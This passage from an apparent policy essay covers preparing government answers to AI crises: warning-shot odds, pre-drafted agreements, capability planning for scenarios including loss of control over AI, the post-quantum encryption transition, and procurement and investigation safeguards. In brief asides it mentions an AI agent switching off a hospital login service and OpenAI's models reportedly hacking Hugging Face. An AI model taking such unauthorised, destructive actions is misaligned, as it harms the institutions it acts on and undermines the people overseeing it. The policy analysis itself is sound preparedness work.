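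Two people discussing Soares's post estimated the chance that a warning shot would help. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%. If one happened, he saw an 80% chance that it would shift enough effort towards safety to matter, and then a 70% chance that the shift would be sufficient. That makes 56% after a warning shot and under 6% overall. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75%, of a good plan at 50%, of enough influence to carry it out at 35%, and of the plan turning a bad future into a good one at 5%. Multiplied together, these give about 0.66%, or just under 0.9% if a warning shot happens.

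Both called their figures rough, and Lifland counted only futures that would otherwise have gone badly, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Much of the gap comes from whom they expected to respond. Larsen relied mainly on AI researchers, whom he thought easier to move than governments. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah also hoped that a warning would change what the companies do. A little evidence from 2026 supports this. OpenAI promised closer monitoring of its training within weeks of telling Australia about the Medicare breach, while the government was still reviewing its options. But a company can withdraw a promise like this more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

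## Preparing other answers in advance and buying more carefully

In the hospital example, the health minister could buy monitoring software in the fourth week because firms had already built it, but nobody had drafted a rule about hospitals that share one login service. Officials in a hurry choose from what exists, so people who want a different outcome can prepare other options in advance or change how governments buy.

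### Agreements drafted before the crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), proposes that governments negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI now and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. Governments would settle the core in advance: what the agreement covers, the main duties, the wording and roughly how to check compliance. They would choose other parts, such as the sector or the institutions involved, from a menu to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would do much of the enforcement.

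After a market crash caused by AI trading agents, for example, governments could add a finance module to the core and turn to the Financial Stability Board, which already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis. The report also proposes "red lines", which are levels or types of risk that governments agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a prepared step, such as reporting an AI-assisted attempt to design a biological weapon.

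The report's precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting years before enough countries were willing to sign, and informal talks let delegates try out ideas without committing their governments. The finished draft evidently helped, but no disaster prompted the agreement. Countries came round gradually, and chemical companies that made replacement refrigerants supported the deal. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how much a draft can help in the weeks after a shock.

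Wilkinson and colleagues also describe the WannaCry attack of May 2017, when malicious software locked computers in British hospitals and around the world. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of the NHS, had not installed it. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise. No international body had the authority to coordinate a response across countries, and little international agreement followed. An answer prepared in advance therefore needs somebody with the power and staff to carry it out.

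### Listing what a government must be able to do

A draft can also be written for the wrong crisis. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They propose that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of planning for the most likely one.

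The method starts with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each class, planners pick a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios per class and 32 in all. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability applies, whether government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A capability is "no-regret" if, in many scenarios, it applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects.

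In the hospital example, a power to make the developer shut down its model might score only 1 for effectiveness, because the agent had already switched off the login service. A team trained to keep hospitals running on paper might score 3, with few side effects. A minister with that list could ask for something besides what the developer was offering.

So far this is a demonstration. The team itself rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out ahead under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions met the standard in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%.

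The choice of scenarios matters as much as the scoring. The US government once derived its list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Birkland criticised the same preoccupation with terrorism in the equipment that the government paid for after 2001.

### Emergency plans, checklists and capacity

China has gone further than most countries in writing AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and give steps for the four phases in Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

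Existing Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, so Zhang and colleagues want to add frontier safety policies. In these documents, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and commits to specific precautions if a model has them. California and New York already require something similar from large developers.

This is also a ready-made answer, and AI companies wrote the first versions. That does not make it a bad one, but the developer usually chooses the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ widely and that outsiders cannot reliably tell when a company has crossed one.

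Advocates for AI safety have been giving one another similar advice online. They suggest that each organisation write a checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and revise it twice a year. The checklist should specify who will explain the event to the public, who will brief officials and which proposal to push in the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. Some people reportedly found such planning very helpful after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but this account is second-hand and does not show that the planning changed any policy.

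Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, are more sceptical of detailed drafts. They prefer to spend heavily now on expert staff, access to information and flexible legal powers, and to leave most rules until the risks are clearer. They argue that rules are hard to change once adopted and that hiring experts takes years. As a warning, they cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Their approach would protect a minister from depending on a vendor's diagnosis, but it would also leave the minister without a text in the week one is needed. A government therefore probably wants both expert staff and a few short drafts they can adapt.

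### The encryption standards that were ready

An answer prepared in advance came into use in December 2026. Much of the encryption that protects websites, payments and software updates relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knew, took too much computing power to solve. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could solve the main ones, so in 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited designs for "post-quantum" replacements.

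Researchers submitted 69 complete designs, and cryptographers spent years trying to break them. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, which had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how users should move to them. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the older methods would be disallowed after 2035, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 and 2031.

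On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government first. Three days earlier the NSA, which protects the government's classified networks, and two other agencies had disclosed the discoveries in general terms. The NSA had also urged operators of those networks to move faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

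The replacement is a set of public standards that no firm owns and anyone may build into a product. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed it in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Some of them will earn money from the change, but they will have to compete for it. Without the standards, the government's advice would have been very different. The standards had also beaten dozens of rivals in public before anyone announced this problem, whereas Kansas lawmakers never made such a comparison.

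The new standards suited this crisis partly by luck. NIST wanted protection against quantum computers, and the standards also turned out to help with a weakness that AI found. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November Anthropic had published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of them. NIST (2026) assessed those results and remains confident in the standards. If the larger weakness had been in that mathematics instead, officials would have been rushing people towards the wrong answer. In 2025 NIST chose a backup that relies on different mathematics, which gives some protection against this.

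Public testing of proposed standards also continues. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that NIST was still evaluating HAWK and that Claude needed about 60 hours to find the attack. Rejecting a candidate costs much less than replacing a standard that banks have already installed.

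Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms affected by the December discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that they also have not said whether the flaws weaken those algorithms or break them completely. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that a common family of short keys was at risk. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already excluded those keys. It is also unknown whether the NSA had found the weaknesses before the companies did.

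Outsiders therefore have good reason to trust the remedy but cannot judge how much hurry is justified. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that engineers had to correct dates in old software before 2000. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants to see any future findings first. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret is reasonable for a while, but a lasting restriction would limit the public attempts to break the standards that gave people confidence in them.

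A prepared answer may go unused. Hurst recalls that federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which lets computers check that they have reached the real address of a website, and NIST can still find federal sites that have not. Purchasing deadlines may work better, because a seller who ignores them loses the sale. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for new purchases for national security systems.

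### Safeguards on a rushed purchase

Most safeguards delay a purchase only if officials start work on them after the incident. Officials can prepare test methods, model contract terms and lists of qualified suppliers beforehand. The evidence for the measures below comes mainly from single cases and arithmetic, since no trial has compared emergency purchases made with and without them.

Requiring a level of performance addresses the problem in Kansas, where the law described one company's product. Officials can write such a requirement in a few days if they know what they want. If they do not, it takes much longer, but the delay is useful. Performance requirements worked for collision-avoidance equipment but did not keep out paperless voting machines.

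Independent tests guard against products that do well only in the seller's demonstration, and they can be quick. To be 95% sure that a gun detector misses fewer than one drawn gun in 20, officials could check that it catches every gun in 59 staged trials. A detector that missed one in 20 would pass all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). An outside team could probably run these trials in several schools within a week or two.

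Measuring the false alarm rate takes longer. If the software ran on 250 cameras for a month without a false alarm, a school with 25 cameras could still average as many as three or four a year. Neither test would cover cases where a gunman keeps the weapon hidden.

An expiry date helps when an emergency purchase would otherwise go unreviewed. It doesn't delay the purchase, although a seller who cannot count on renewal may charge more. After Hurricane Katrina, FEMA's acting director promised to reopen four no-bid contracts, but the promise was not kept, which supports writing the date into the contract. An expiry date forces a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the arrangement ends. Congress put expiry dates on many Patriot Act powers, then made nearly all of them permanent in 2006.

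If leaving costs too much, a buyer will renew whatever the date, so exit terms belong in the first contract. Suppose the town below the dam had also been offered sirens that other firms' software could control, for $50,000 more, with a $60,000 cost to switch. When the county's free network arrived six years later, the town would have paid $60,000 to leave instead of $200,000 to stay for another five years, a saving of $140,000. The more expensive sirens are the better buy if the town thinks the chance of wanting to switch is above about 36% (50,000 ÷ 140,000).

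Asking every bidder for an exit price adds little time, but a seller with no competitors can refuse. Hurst suggests a practical version for encryption. Before signing, the buyer asks the vendor to show how to change the algorithm that its device uses to check its own software. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. Officials can also cite a public warning from the NSA when colleagues ask why the contract needs such a clause.

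Limits on free services are meant for cases like Microsoft's White House Offer. A ban would be a mistake, since free help may be the fastest protection available after an attack. An agency could instead accept free services on condition that the vendor states the later price in advance and that any paid contract goes out to competition. A free year leaves ample time to hold one. Some firms would offer less on these terms. The evidence for these limits comes from the Microsoft case alone, and a competition might still favour the firm whose software is already installed.

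### Investigation before a mandate

The slowest safeguard is to wait for an independent finding about the cause before making a purchase mandatory. This would have helped after TWA Flight 800, but investigators took four years, and no government would wait that long after a suspected bombing. A government can instead buy equipment for a limited period during the inquiry and decide on a permanent rule after investigators report. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary findings, with basic facts about a crash, within about a month.

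The United States tried to create a similar body for computer security. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, and told it to review that breach first. The board instead reviewed a flaw in a widely used logging program, and it never examined SolarWinds. Agencies therefore decided whether to pay for Microsoft's security suite without an independent account of what had gone wrong. The board's 2024 report on the Chinese email intrusion did blame Microsoft, so it could criticise a powerful supplier.

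The board was weakly designed. It could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and its members were officials and executives serving part-time, some from security firms that compete with the companies it might review. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. gabsherm counts the board among the advisory bodies that have gone dormant or that government dissolved during an investigation.

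A new president was able to stop the work because only an executive order protected it. The NTSB has a statute, full-time members and the power to demand evidence. An investigator of AI incidents would need at least as much, because the developer holds most of the records. Congress would have to pass a law to grant those powers, and because that is slow, the work should be done before the next incident.

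### Advocates who are also waiting for a problem

People who keep a treaty or a bill ready for the next disaster are, like sellers, policy entrepreneurs with a solution waiting for a problem. Some of their advice strengthens the resemblance. gabsherm recommends circulating clear definitions of the problem beforehand, so that they fill the gap when a crisis comes. Others urge advocates to prepare materials that present an incident as a sign of the general danger of advanced AI, and to use them within the first two or three days. Investigators will rarely know the cause by then.

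Advocates can reply that if they stay silent in those first days, a company will describe the event instead. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI, far more than safety groups can match. That imbalance is a reason to want more people to speak, but it is not evidence that any of them understands the incident.

A better reply is that most advocates earn nothing from a sale, which removes one motive but leaves others. Like the experts behind emissions trading, advocates can come to earn their living from the tool they promote, and an organisation whose donors want a ban on advanced AI would find it hard to say that an incident gave no support for one. Public-interest groups can also do great damage when they are wrong, because a law applies to more people than a contract does.

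The objection shows that good intentions do not make a ready answer legitimate, but it is not a good argument against preparing one, since the alternative is to choose from whatever firms happen to sell. Advocates could answer much of the objection by stating publicly, before any incident, which events would support their proposal and which would not. A group that wants licences for training advanced models might say that a model showing unexpected abilities would support its proposal, but a hospital being hacked because of weak passwords would not.

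### What makes one ready answer more legitimate

Four questions distinguish the cases better than asking who wrote the answer. The table applies them to the encryption standards, the gun-detection criteria that Kansas lawmakers passed in 2024, and a hypothetical draft law banning the training of more advanced models.

| Question | Encryption standards | Kansas criteria | Draft ban on training |
|---|---|---|---|
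| Does it address a cause that a disinterested investigator found? | Probably, but outsiders cannot check the details | No independent finding pointed to this product first | Only if the model's abilities caused the harm |
| Could critics attack it before the incident? | Yes, for years | Rivals could not speak at the hearing | Yes, if its supporters had published it |
| Who can supply it or carry it out? | Any competent firm | One firm at the time | Government |
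| Can government change course later? | Yes, if the equipment can change algorithms | Fairly easily, since schools kept their own cameras | Yes in law, especially with an expiry date |

The question about cause should carry the most weight, because an answer can pass the other three and still have nothing to do with what happened. Often nobody knows the cause in the first weeks. The other questions then matter more, because a wrong diagnosis will do less harm if many people have tried to break the answer, several suppliers can provide it and government can drop it.

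Preparing emergency powers in advance also raises a problem of legitimacy. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define beforehand the conditions that would trigger these powers, subject to democratic accountability. But few voters follow the drafting of a power not yet in use, and once it takes effect they may have no time to object. A legislature could reduce this risk by publishing the trigger conditions and letting the power lapse after a month unless members vote to continue it. This would not delay the response on the first day, and members would know more about the cause of the crisis by the time they voted.
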